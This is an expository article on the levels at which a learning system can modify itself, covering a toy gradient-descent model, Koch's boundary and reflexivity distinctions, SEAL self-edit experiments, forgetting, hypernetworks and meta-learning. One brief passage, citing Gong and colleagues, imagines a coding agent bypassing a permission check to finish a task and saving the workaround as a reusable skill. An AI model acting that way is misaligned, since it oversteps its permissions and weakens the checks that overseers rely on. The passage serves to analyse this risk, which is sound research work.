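# Levels at which a learning system can modify itself

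## What can a learning system change about itself, and when is the change its own?

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour changes with experience, whereas an ordinary program follows the rules its programmers wrote. Most learning systems today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the designers want. Language models, which produce the text in chatbots and coding assistants, are neural networks. People usually choose the training examples, the training procedure and the measure of success. A self-modifying learning system does part of that work itself and, in doing so, makes a lasting change to one or more of its parts.

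The idea of self-improving machines is several decades old. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two early versions. In 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined machines designing more capable machines. In 1987, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey, proposed letting evolution work on learning procedures as well as on the solutions those procedures find. But self-modification doesn't necessarily improve a system. For example, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2015 classification by Roman Yampolskiy whose lowest level includes polymorphic viruses, malicious programs that change their own code.

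Researchers now use the same terms for programs that have little in common. Some language models write training material that a separate procedure uses to adjust their weights. Some coding agents rewrite the software around a language model but leave its weights unchanged. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the methods of recursive self-improvement, in which the modified system goes on to produce further modifications. Comparing such programs requires a list of the parts that could change and a rule for deciding whether a change is the program's own.

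### The five parts in one training step

The introduction to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* lists four components of a machine learning problem: data, a model, an objective function that measures how well the model does, and an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters. It compares the parameters to knobs, and describes a family of models as everything one can get by turning them. "Model" therefore covers both the current setting of the knobs (the weights) and the choice of which knobs exist (the architecture). Separating the two gives five levels at which a system can change: the training data, the weights, the learning rule, the architecture and the objective.

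All five appear in a single step of gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss on the data

The objective is the loss, a number that measures error. Its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, so subtracting the gradient moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rule is the whole update procedure, including the subtraction and the step size. The architecture is part of the loss and has no separate symbol in the formula, because measuring error requires a prediction, and the architecture determines how the weights and input combine to make one.

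The smallest possible model multiplies its input x by a single weight w. Suppose it starts at w = 0 and trains on one example, (1, 2), meaning that the right answer for input 1 is 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input, which is (0 − 2) × 1 = −2. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.2. Further steps move w towards 2, where the error is zero.

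Now change one part at a time, always from the same start.

If the example is (2, 4) instead, the error is −4 and the input is 2, so the gradient is −8 and w becomes 0.8. The new example lies on the same line as the old one, so training still moves w toward 2.

Keep the original example and raise the step size to 0.4. The gradient is −2 again, and w again becomes 0.8.

Adding a bias term b to the architecture makes the model predict w times x plus b. Both numbers receive a gradient of −2, and one step gives w = b = 0.2. More importantly, the bias expands what the model can represent. Without it, the model predicts 0 for input 0 whatever the value of w, so training cannot fit both of the examples (0, 1) and (1, 2). With the bias, w = b = 1 fits both exactly.

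Finally, we can change the objective so that the target is one unit above the recorded answer. The target is then 3 instead of 2, the gradient is −3, and w becomes 0.3.

### What carries over to the next task

The edit to the data and the edit to the step size both produced 0.8, and the two runs stay identical after that, passing through 1.28 and 1.568 on their way to 2. This is because doubling both numbers in an example multiplies its gradient by four at every value of w, which changes each update by the same amount as quadrupling the step size. Someone who watched only the weights on this task could not tell which edit had been made.

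The two systems differ on the next task, when w is reset to 0 and both train on the original example (1, 2). The system with the larger step size reaches 0.8 again. The system whose data changed reaches only 0.2, because its altered example belonged to the previous task and is no longer used.

| Part edited | Edit | Result on the first task | After a restart, one step on (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
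| None | none | w = 0.2 | w = 0.2 |
| Training data | (2, 4) replaces (1, 2) | w = 0.8 | w = 0.2 |
| Weights | 0.8 written directly into w | w = 0.8 | w = 0.2 |
| Learning rule | step size 0.4 | w = 0.8 | w = 0.8 |
| Architecture | bias term added | w = b = 0.2 | w = b = 0.2 |
| Objective | aim one unit above the answer | w = 0.3 | w = 0.3 |

A change's effect on later learning reveals its level. It also distinguishes a change to the objective from a change to the data. For example, one system's objective could be altered to aim at 1 more than each target, while another system's data is changed from (1, 2) to (1, 3). Both systems would aim at 3 on this example, but on a new example, (1, 5), only the system with the altered objective would aim at 6.

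Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, proposes a test that distinguishes local from structural changes in both people and machines. After a local change, such as an adjustment of weights, a system should have learned something new but still learn in much the same way. After a structural change, to the learning procedure or to a rule that controls other rules, its pattern of learning should differ across several tasks. Koch reports no experiment with the test. A precursor is the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun's operational definition of "learning to learn", which Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) quote at the start of their survey, *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*. By that definition, a learner learns to learn if its performance on tasks from a family improves with the number of tasks it has seen.

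Thrun's criterion alone can't show which level of a system changed. As Hospedales and colleagues point out, it admits ordinary transfer learning, where a network starts a new task with weights from an old one. If w stays at 0.8 in the toy model instead of being reset, one step on (1, 2) with the original step size gives 0.92, which is closer to the answer than the 0.2 reached after a reset. The learner does better on its second task even though its learning rule hasn't changed. A transfer test therefore has to reset every part except the one being tested.

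It is hard to say whether a system's starting weights are part of its learning procedure. MAML, a well-known method, searches for initial weights that need only a few gradient steps to work on any task in a family. Hospedales and colleagues count such a starting point as knowledge about how to learn, alongside learned optimizers, losses, architectures and datasets. It seems sensible to treat starting weights as part of the learning procedure if the system restores them before every task, but not if they are merely left over from the last task.

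Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, divide the system differently, along five axes: update rules, the set of functions the learner can represent, architecture, the computing substrate, and the scheduler that selects and approves edits. The step size and the bias term illustrate their distinction between learning rule and architecture. In their example, a learner fits polynomials. Switching its optimizer changes how it searches a fixed set of curves, while raising the degree of the polynomial adds curves it could not represent before. They can treat architecture as part of representation because they study when learning remains statistically possible, and architecture affects that only through the functions it makes available. Training settings don't all belong on the same axis, since a learning rate is part of the update rule, while the depth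 of a network changes what it can represent.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) raises a more radical objection, that learning algorithms and architectures are "fundamentally the same concepts" operating on different material. Its evidence is mathematical. Gradient descent with momentum, a common optimizer, moves the weights by a running sum of past gradients. That sum is itself updated by gradient steps on a small objective of its own, so the optimizer contains a learner. Linear attention, a component of some language models, updates an internal table with every word it reads. This update is also a gradient step, so the architecture contains a learning rule. The paper suggests sorting the parts of a system by how often each one updates.

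The derivations show that a label such as "weight" or "learning rule" depends on which loop one is describing. They don't remove the difference between 0.8 and 0.2 after the restart, which in Behrouz and colleagues' terms is a difference between a part that changes slowly and one that changes fast. So anyone who assigns a change to a level has to say what counts as the next task. Koch similarly requires a stated timescale, even to define a system that modifies nothing.

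### Where the system ends

The example has not yet specified what made the change. Koch calls a transformation endogenous self-modification when the system's own functioning produces it, rather than an outside intervention alone, and adds that this definition means nothing until someone specifies the system's boundary. For the toy model, three choices of boundary give three different answers.

If we draw the boundary around the model alone, the system contains only the number w and an instruction to multiply. It can only turn an input into a prediction. The loss, the gradient and the subtraction are all outside the boundary, so when a trainer changes w from 0 to 0.2, the model has not modified itself.

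If we widen the system's boundary to include the optimizer and the loss, the operation that changes w is inside the system, so this larger system modifies its own weights. An engineer who raises the step size to 0.4 still acts on it from outside.

If we widen the system's boundary again to include the whole training pipeline, and the pipeline contains a program that tries several step sizes and adopts the best, then raising the step size is also a change the system makes to itself. If we include the engineers too, every change to the model counts as self-modification by a company, and calling it that no longer tells us anything about machine learning.

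The model did not change between the first description and the last. Koch argues that widening the boundary changes the object under discussion but does not establish any stronger kind of self-modification in the original part. Treating evidence about a pipeline as evidence about the network inside it is a mistake. Koch asks authors to state their unit of analysis and forbids them to change it between examples without saying so.

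The question is partly about words, because the boundary can be chosen freely. "Does the model modify itself?" has no answer until "model" has a fixed meaning. After that, the answer is a matter of fact, because one can inspect whether the operation that changed the part lies inside or outside the boundary. A change can count as the system's own even if something outside influenced it. The example (1, 2) came from the world under all three boundaries, and Koch concedes that the distinction between inside and outside is porous for any system in contact with an environment.

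Surveys of language-model agents tend to define self-modification broadly. Ren and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus its scaffold, the surrounding program that supplies prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They recognise two ways for such an agent to improve itself. It can edit its scaffold directly, or its behaviour can generate data that an update rule then uses to adjust the model's weights. The update rule may be an external optimization procedure. On Koch's terms, the indirect route is self-modification only if the optimizer falls within the system's boundary, and it is uncertain whether it does for self-editing language models.

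A change must also last. Ren and colleagues separate an agent's configuration from its execution state, the intermediate plans and working memory that it typically discards when a task ends. When a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, its state changes but its weights do not, so it answers differently only for the rest of that conversation. A note that the agent saves in permanent memory and consults next week is part of its configuration. The division is less sharp in practice, so Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, treat persistence as a scale from a single episode to later sessions and later versions of the system.

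### Target, mechanism and criterion

Describing a self-modification requires more than identifying the part that changed. Koch distinguishes the target of a change, the mechanism that makes it and the criterion that selects it. In the toy example, w is the target, the gradient step is the mechanism and the loss is the criterion. One component can play more than one of these roles, but each role can vary while the others stay fixed.

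Plain gradient descent uses the loss to set the direction of each step and keeps the step whether or not it helped. Systems that edit deeper parts of themselves usually add an acceptance test, which decides whether to keep a proposed change. Suppose a program proposes raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.4 and keeps the edit if one step on (1, 2) then ends with a lower loss. The loss is 0.72 instead of 1.62, so the edit passes. The next task is (3, 6), which lies on the same line and has the same correct weight. From a fresh start, the old step size would have taken w to 1.8 and then 1.98, but the new one takes it to 7.2 and then −11.52, and the error grows without limit.

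The acceptance test in this case covered only one task, but the edit affected all of them. Koch states more generally that the higher the target of a modification, the further its effects can reach into later modifications. Wang and colleagues describe the statistical side of the same problem, in which a learner that chooses among update rules on limited evidence can overfit its choice to that evidence, even when every available rule is sound.

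Wang and colleagues also distinguish the loss from what they call utility, the quantity an agent uses to approve changes to itself. Utility may include compute use or validation scores as well as error. "The objective" of a self-modifying system can therefore mean either the measure used to train its weights or the one used to approve its edits, and the two may conflict.

The division of roles also matters for safety. Gong and colleagues imagine a coding agent that bypasses a permission check to finish a task. The workaround earns a high score, so the agent stores it as a reusable skill, and later workflows repeat it. The fault lies in a criterion that rewards finished tasks and does not account for the permission violation; the mechanism that writes skills may be working correctly. In their model of an improvement round, they therefore separate generating candidates from selecting and committing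 one, and they do not assume that a selected change is an improvement.

Methods also differ in who proposes a change. Zhou and colleagues sort them by whether the agent forms the update itself, a separate "teacher" forms it from the agent's records, or the two share the work. They class the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, as shared because a diagnosis guides the agent's edit and an evaluation determines whether the new version enters the archive of agents from which later versions descend. Two systems that both rewrite their code can differ in all these ways.

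Hospedales and colleagues had already drawn a similar three-way division in 2020 for meta-learning, where an outer loop changes how an inner loop learns its tasks. They separated what the outer loop learns, how it searches and what goal it serves. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) sorts existing systems by the part they treat as changeable and finds that the operator doing the improving is almost always a fixed program. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes recursive self-improvement by whether a retained change alters how the system produces the next one. A larger step size does so in a small way, since it alters every later change to w, but it doesn't make the program that proposed it any better at proposing changes.

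A criterion can become a target too, although some standard has to hold still while the system judges the replacement.

### Blind and reflexive change

A system can change a part of itself without having any description of that part. Koch calls such a change blind. Gradient descent is the standard example, if we again count the optimizer as part of the system. It changes w, but nothing in it represents the fact that learning is under way. A change is reflexive when a representation of its target or mechanism helps cause it, as when a person puts a strategy into words, finds a flaw in it and revises it.

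Reflexivity is independent of depth. An outer loop could raise the toy model's step size by gradient descent, just as the inner loop adjusts w, which would be a blind change to the learning rule. Alternatively, a program could read a written account of its own training procedure, detect that the loss is falling slowly, and increase the step size for that reason. Both make the same edit at the same level, but only the second is reflexive.

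To make a reflexive change, a system must have a description of itself and be able to change itself by acting on that description. Koch takes this condition from older work on computational reflection, particularly Brian Smith's 1984 system 3-LISP. In 3-LISP, a program can hold a representation of its own interpreter and affect how it runs by acting on that representation. A person with a complete map of their own brain would have the description but still could not adjust one chosen synapse. Engineers' access does not count either, because a company's ability to read and overwrite every weight in a language model does not show what the model itself represents or controls.

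Koch therefore wants three separate measurements: what a system represents about its own functioning, what it can change from within, and whether the representation contributes to the change. The last is the hardest to obtain. A coding agent that reads its own source code before editing it is an obvious candidate for reflexive change, but it might have made the same edit from general knowledge of how such programs are written. One could test this by giving the agent a false description of its code and seeing whether the edit follows the description.

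Self-descriptions can also mislead. Koch cites 2005 experiments on choice blindness by Johansson and colleagues, in which people gave reasons for choices they had not made. A change based on a mistaken self-description is still reflexive, but it may well be worse than a blind change that responds to measured error.

### Why the levels form only a partial order

The five parts are only partly ordered, so they don't form a ladder on which systems can be ranked by the highest rung they reach. The learning rule stands above the weights because it determines how they change, and a measure used to approve edits to the learning rule stands above the rule. But the architecture and the step size have no such order. One can add the bias term without changing the step size, or raise the step size without changing the architecture, and neither part governs the other. Koch places changes to both in a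 single structural regime and calls the linear numbering of rules an idealization, since real architectures may be distributed, recurrent or only partially ordered. The ordering by update frequency that Behrouz and colleagues propose also leaves ties between parts that update equally often and do not depend on each other's results.

Even when one part of a system stands above another, the higher part can change without the lower one changing. If the step size rises to 0.4 and the system never trains again, the learning rule has changed but w is still 0. Agents that rewrite the code around frozen weights do this in practice. Ren and colleagues define one class of update that changes the scaffold but not the weights, and another that does the reverse. Gong and colleagues make the same observation about how long a change lasts, how much of the system is open to change and how far the loop runs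 without outside help. These dimensions "need not increase together", and they do not measure intelligence. A model that adjusts its weights every night by a fixed rule and an agent that rewrites its tools around a fixed model have each changed something the other has not, so a single scale of self-modification cannot rank them.

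## Does a model that writes its own training data modify itself?

A language model has no direct access to its own weights, but it can influence them by writing text that another program then trains it on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, SEAL. When given a new passage or puzzle, the model in SEAL writes a self-edit, a text that specifies training data for its own update and sometimes the training settings. Finetuning, or further training of an already trained model, then changes the model's weights using the self-edit.

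Training the model on the passage as it stands would be simpler, but language models often learn to recite a sentence without learning to use it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured this with invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They trained models either on two fixed wordings of a fact or on 24 varied examples of it, such as paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences. They then asked new questions and graded each answer twice. The lenient grade accepted any answer that contained the fact, while the strict grade required the right conclusion, for instance that a Zorvathine vessel would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points above strict ones after training on the fixed wordings, but only 3 to 4 points above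 after training on the varied examples.

A different language model wrote those varied examples. In SEAL, the model that has to learn the passage writes the examples itself, and training improves the ones it writes.

### How SEAL turns text into weights

In one cycle on a factual passage, the model reads the passage and a fixed prompt that asks for a list of implications, and it writes five such lists. For each list, the program finetunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list, then asks the copy questions without showing it the passage. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the replies against reference answers. The program keeps the list whose copy scored best and finetunes the original model to write that list in response to that passage.

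The copies don't need new values for every weight. SEAL uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a large matrix of weights W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

adapted matrix = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With a rank of 32, the value SEAL uses for passages, B is 4,000 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,000, so training adjusts only 256,000 numbers. Engineers call the pair an adapter. They can permanently add the product BA to W without changing the architecture.

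Sampling self-edits, scoring them and imitating the best is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of correct examples. Zweiger and colleagues also tried two more elaborate algorithms, but training with them was unstable. An unusual difficulty is that the value of a self-edit depends on the weights it will change, so one that helps the current model may not help a later version. The researchers therefore scored each self-edit on the version of the model that wrote it and didn't reuse old scores.

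SEAL changes weights in two places, and both changes start from the same point:

copy's weights = finetune(current weights, passage and self-edit)

next weights = finetune(current weights, best self-edits)

The inner loop produces the copy, which stores the passage. During training, the program uses the copy only to score the self-edit. The outer loop produces the next version of the model, which inherits nothing from the copies' adapters but has been trained to write the kind of self-edit that scored well.

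If we consider only the network, finetuning on a passage and the outer loop both change weights. The restart test from the toy model distinguishes them. If we give the models from before and after the outer loop a new passage, with no adapter left over from earlier passages, the later model writes more useful training data and the system learns more from the passage. So if the system includes the finetuning code, the outer loop has altered part of its learning procedure, even though only weights changed.

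### Learning facts from a passage

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them. The outer loop ran for two rounds of 50 passages each. Zweiger and colleagues then tested the system on 200 other passages with 974 questions. They first updated the model on one passage at a time, and later updated it on all 200 in a single run.

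| Data for the update | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and self-edits, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the bare passage barely helped, but training on implications the model had written itself helped a good deal, even before the outer loop had run. The outer loop then added 7.3 points for single passages but only 2.8 points when the model learned all 200 together. In the single-passage test, SEAL beat training on data from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, by 0.7 points, or about seven questions out of 974.

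The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the outer loop of reinforcement learning. In an appendix, Zweiger and colleagues report that asking for a "long list" of implications instead of a "list" raised accuracy from 39.7% to 49.3% without any reinforcement learning. Asking the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways gave 49.4%. Both beat the 47.0% that the trained model reached with the original prompt. Reinforcement learning still helped with every prompt they tried, and raised accuracy with the rewriting prompt to 55.6%. They report a benefit of roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, but their figures for the long-list prompt show a rise of only 2.5 points, from 49.3% to 51.8%. Reinforcement learning on the original prompt may have partly taught the model to write more, which a person could have requested by adding the word "long".

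### Choosing the training settings for a puzzle

In the passage test, people chose the learning rate and every other finetuning setting. The second test let the model make some of these choices for puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the transformation that links each pair and applies it to a new grid. The model wrote a self-edit for each puzzle by filling in a fixed set of options. It turned four kinds of data augmentation on or off, such as adding rotated or resized versions of the example grids. It also set the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data), and chose whether the loss counted every token (a word or piece of text) or only those in the output.

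Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solved none of the test puzzles when it was given each puzzle's examples in its prompt but was not updated. Updates based on its own choices succeeded 20% of the time before reinforcement learning and 72.5% after it. The best configuration designed by people succeeded every time.

These percentages come from very few puzzles. The model trained on 11 and was tested on 8 new ones, with five self-edits for each, so 72.5% means 29 successes in 40 attempts and 20% means 8. Zweiger and colleagues also chose puzzles that this small model could solve under a good configuration, which largely explains the 100%. The human designers used a single configuration for all puzzles, so the model may have learned one good default, and the experiment can't show whether it learned to fit the settings to each puzzle.

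The two tests open different parts of the system:

| Part | Passage test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model writes implications from a fixed prompt | Model picks from ready-made augmentations |
| Weights | Change in both loops | Change in both loops |
| Learning rule | People fix it | Model sets learning rate and epochs |
| Architecture | Fixed | Fixed |
| Loss for the update | People fix it | Model picks which tokens count |
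| Source of the reward | Reference answers | Correct solution of the puzzle |

In the puzzle test, the model can therefore change part of the learning rule and a small part of the inner loop's objective, but only for one update at a time, because it fills in a new form for each puzzle. The tendency to fill in the form well does last, because it is stored in the weights. Gradient descent still applies each update, and the outer algorithm stays as its designers wrote it. The designers also discarded any configuration that needed more than 375 training steps, so the model could not earn a reward by training for very long.

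The reward screens self-edits only while the outer loop is running. Afterwards, the program applies any self-edit the model writes, even a harmful one.

### Is the change the model's own?

SEAL arguably modifies itself because the text it writes affects how well a finetuned copy of it performs. With the same passage, starting weights and finetuning code, a copy finetuned on the passage alone gains less than one point, while a copy also finetuned on implications the model wrote gains seven. The copy answers without seeing the passage, so the gain does not depend on having it in the prompt. The model also gets better at writing this text with training, unlike a program that produces data by a fixed recipe.

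The argument against calling this self-modification is that the network only produces text. Code outside it runs the finetuning, and the network can neither inspect the result nor undo it. The questions and answers used to select which self-edits it learns to imitate also come from outside. Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that the writer and the learner need not be the same model. A separate teacher model could write the edits and be rewarded according to how much the student improves. Their comparison with GPT-4.1 comes close to testing this, since GPT-4.1 wrote data for a model it had never trained with and the result was almost as good as SEAL's. When the model learned 200 passages together, however, the implications it wrote before being trained to write them beat GPT-4.1's by 1.6 points. That might mean that a model learns better from its own wording, but a gap of about 16 questions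 is weak evidence.

The teacher argument shows that these gains don't require self-editing, but it doesn't rule out that self-editing takes place. The objection about outside code holds if the system is only the network, but not if it includes the finetuning code. The answer key is outside the system in either case, so people still determine what counts as an improvement.

In the main experiments, each test passage starts from the same weights, so the copy that has learned one passage never writes the self-edit for the next. This somewhat weakens the claim that the model modifies itself. Self-modification is interesting because a changed system can produce the next change, and this feedback does occur during the outer loop's rounds and in a separate experiment with successive edits.

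SEAL also needs very little self-knowledge. The model is given the passage but not its own weights, which would not fit in a prompt. In Koch's terms, the change is close to blind, because a list of implications represents the passage and not the process of learning it. The puzzle prompt, however, tells the model that it is configuring a training pipeline. It is unknown whether this description influences the model's choices or the model simply repeats settings that earned rewards.

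### Giving the model more of the choices

SEAL overtook the GPT-4.1 data after two rounds of the outer loop and improved little after that. Zweiger and colleagues attribute the small later gains to the model quickly settling on one style, splitting a passage into short, separate facts.

Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, repeated the passage test with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and found that more rounds of training can lower accuracy. With the prompt for implications, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 27.4% over four rounds. With the rewriting prompt, it fell from 50.3% to 40.7% as the rewritten passages became shorter. Cheong and colleagues suspect that long rewrites contained more small factual errors, so selection favoured short, safe ones, which left facts out.

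Cheong and colleagues changed SEAL's method by leaving the original passage out of the training data, rewarding two self-edits per passage instead of one, and grading with another model. They also kept training settings that Zweiger and colleagues had tuned for Qwen2.5-7B, and their model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Any of these differences could account for the decline. The experiment is weak evidence against SEAL's figures, but it shows that training a model to imitate its best self-edits can still make it worse at writing them.

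The main question was whether the model could do better if it also wrote the instruction for producing the data and chose the finetuning settings. One version of the system kept an archive of earlier instructions with their scores and showed the model the two best and the two worst. Its accuracy began at 4.4% because the model had proposed too high a learning rate and the update ruined the model. This is the same divergence as in the toy model, but in a real system. Accuracy then rose to 45.1% after two rounds and fell back to 36.5%. A version without the archive stayed between 26% and 29%.

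In four rounds, neither version matched the 50.3% that a person's one-sentence rewriting prompt had achieved before any training. Letting the model change more of the learning procedure gave it more ways to fail. The search also narrowed quickly. With the archive, the similarity among the five instructions proposed in each round rose from 0.81 to 0.98 (the maximum is 1), and they converged on a mixture of the two best human prompts that Cheong and colleagues had put in the archive at the start.

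### Edits that undo earlier edits

A system that modifies itself repeatedly has to preserve what it learned before. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material erases what they learned earlier. SEAL's reward depends only on the current passage, so it doesn't discourage forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on eight passages in a row, accuracy on the earlier ones declined gradually but didn't collapse.

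*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied SEAL's procedure to instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B over a longer sequence of 100 passages, and the model's accuracy collapsed. Accuracy averaged 13.7% immediately after each update, and by the end the model correctly answered only 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages. Without any updates, the model scored 28.2%. A frozen SEAL model had written all the implications in advance, so the collapse came from repeatedly updating the same weights, not from a decline in the quality of the implications.

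Their own system, SCoL, has the model choose where to store a passage. The model names up to 10 of its 28 layers, the successive stages of computation in the network, and the program attaches adapters to those layers only. During training, the program tries ten such choices for every passage and makes the best one permanent. The score of a choice is

reward = accuracy on the new passage − average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

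The retained update changes the model that chooses layers for the next passage, so SCoL contains the feedback that SEAL's main tests lack. After 50 passages, the outer loop resets to the weights from the start of the round and trains them to prefer the choices that scored well.

SCoL scored 35.4% immediately after an update and 20.5% on earlier passages at the end of the sequence. Without the penalty for forgetting, the score on earlier passages was 14.6%. A fixed rule that always updates the last ten layers scored 20.1% on earlier passages but only 28.8% immediately after an update, so the model's choice of layers helped it learn new passages but hardly affected how much it retained. After 100 self-edits, SCoL's score on earlier passages was still below the 28.2% of the untouched model, which had never read them.

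A second version of SCoL uses no questions and answers. Its reward is the rise in the probability the model assigns to the new text, minus a penalty for any fall on earlier texts. It scored 42.3% on a test of 40 long documents, against 38.0% for the same model with the whole document in its prompt. The difference is about two documents, so the result mainly shows that this kind of system can run without outside labels. Models that supply their own reward raise further problems, which belong in the discussion of changes to the objective.

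How a system writes its training data also affects what it forgets. O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty invented facts into a model one after another. Afterward, the model correctly answered 1% of the questions about earlier facts when they had used fixed wordings for every fact, and 46% when they had used varied examples. They then tested separately how the format of an early fact and the format of the ten facts after it affected retention. The model retained the early fact 8% to 9% of the time if the later facts came in fixed wordings and 44% to 48% if they came in varied examples. The format of the early fact made no clear difference.

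This matters for self-editing because a badly written self-edit for one passage can damage what the model learned from earlier ones, and a reward that tests only the current passage doesn't measure that damage. Varied data evidently doesn't fully prevent it, since SEAL's implications are varied and the 100-passage test still ended at 1.3%. The experiments differ too much in length, material and training settings to say why one went so much worse than the other. Forgetting may also be less permanent than the scores suggest. When a model trained on fixed wordings could no longer answer any question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in the fact's log-probability from training.

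### Networks that write the weight change directly

SEAL is slow to train because scoring a self-edit requires finetuning a model on it and testing the result. Zweiger and colleagues report that each evaluation takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three repetitions needs 750 evaluations, which took about six hours on two high-end processors.

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, or a change to those weights, which avoids finetuning at the moment of use. In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained one that produces the matrices A and B of an adapter from a short description of a task in a single pass. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the description and a label for the part of the target model that the adapter will modify. They used 479 tasks with 128 descriptions each, and adjusted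 the hypernetwork so that the target model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, performed well with the adapters.

On ten benchmarks absent from the training data, the generated adapters raised average accuracy from 55.8% to 67.7%. One ordinary adapter trained on all 479 tasks reached 66.3%, so most of the gain came from training on those tasks, and tailoring the adapter to the description added 1.4 points. The hypernetwork had to learn from performance on the tasks, because it failed on new ones when Charakorn and colleagues trained it only to reproduce existing adapters.

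*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart to SEAL's passage test. It trains a hypernetwork to generate an adapter from a document instead of a task description, so that the model with the adapter alone gives the same answers as it would with the document in its prompt. On SQuAD, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it gets when it can read the passage, and generating the adapter took less than a second. This percentage isn't comparable to SEAL's 47.0%, which is an absolute accuracy for a different model, graded differently. The method clearly saves time, but it depends on first training the hypernetwork at length on a very large number of documents.

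*Internalizer* (2026) extends the method to a much larger model, describing a hypernetwork for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, twenty times as many as any earlier target. With an adapter made from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without the adapter. The test supplies the correct preceding text at every step, so it measures recitation. Given the Zorvathine experiments, we can't assume that the model can also use what it recites.

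Using a separate adapter for each document avoids forgetting, since no update overwrites another, but every new document adds another adapter. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to combine them. Adapters finetuned on different documents are nearly orthogonal (they change the weights in almost unrelated directions), while those produced by hypernetworks are much more similar to one another. Yang and colleagues got better results when they merged the hypernetwork's intermediate representations of the documents and generated one adapter from the result than when they merged finished adapters.

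SEAL's model writes data that gradient descent then uses to change the weights, whereas a hypernetwork computes the weight change directly. In Text-to-LoRA and Doc-to-LoRA, the hypernetwork is a separate network that stays fixed after training, so the adapters it produces don't affect how it makes later ones. The target model still contributes to its own update in Doc-to-LoRA, because the hypernetwork works from the activity that the document produces in the target's layers. *vSFT* (2026) is closer to a continuing process, because its agent repeatedly uses a hypernetwork to update its own weights while it works, in response to a supervisor's comments.

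When used, these hypernetworks all turn a document into a weight change, which SEAL does with gradient descent. People train a network to make this conversion instead of specifying the steps themselves.

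## Can a system learn its own learning rule?

A person chose the toy model's step size of 0.1, and it was a poor choice, since a step size of 1 would take the model to the right answer in a single step. A program could find that value by gradient descent, in the same way that gradient descent finds w. Meta-learning generalizes this idea, and two equations describe its inner and outer loops:

inner update: new w = U(w, data; φ)

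outer update: new φ = φ − outer step size × gradient of the loss after inner learning

U is the learning rule, and φ (phi) stands for the adjustable numbers inside it. The inner loop changes w and holds φ fixed. The outer loop runs the inner loop, measures how well the model does afterwards, and moves φ in the direction that would have improved the result.

In the toy model, φ is just the step size, a. From w = 0 on the example (1, 2), the gradient is −2, so one inner step gives w = 2a. The loss is then ½(2a − 2)² = 2(1 − a)². At a = 0.1, the gradient of this loss with respect to a is −3.6, so one outer step with step size 0.1 raises a to 0.46. The next outer step raises it to 0.676, and further steps bring it close to 1.

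On the example (3, 6), however, a step size of 1 takes w from 0 to 18 instead of 2. If the outer loop trains on both tasks, the best single step size is about 0.112, which takes w to 2.02 on (3, 6) but only to 0.22 on (1, 2). A rule that also divided the gradient by the square of the input would reach 2 in one step on either task, but the outer loop can't find that rule when it can adjust only a. Designers of meta-learners therefore give U more inputs and more adjustable numbers, often by making it a small neural network.

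### What the outer loop can learn

MAML, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns a starting point for the weights. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* explains that MAML evaluates the starting point only after the inner steps, so the result differs from ordinary training on all the tasks at once. Suppose the tasks are (1, 2), whose correct weight is 2, and (3, 12), whose correct weight is 4, and the inner loop takes one step of size 0.1. Ordinary training on both examples settles at w = 3.8, because the same error in w produces a larger loss on (3, 12). MAML settles at 2.2. One step on (3, 12) removes nine-tenths of the error in w from any starting point, so it is better to start near the correct weight for (1, 2), where learning is slower. After one step on each task, the combined loss is 0.16 when starting from 2.2 and 1.31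 when starting from 3.8.

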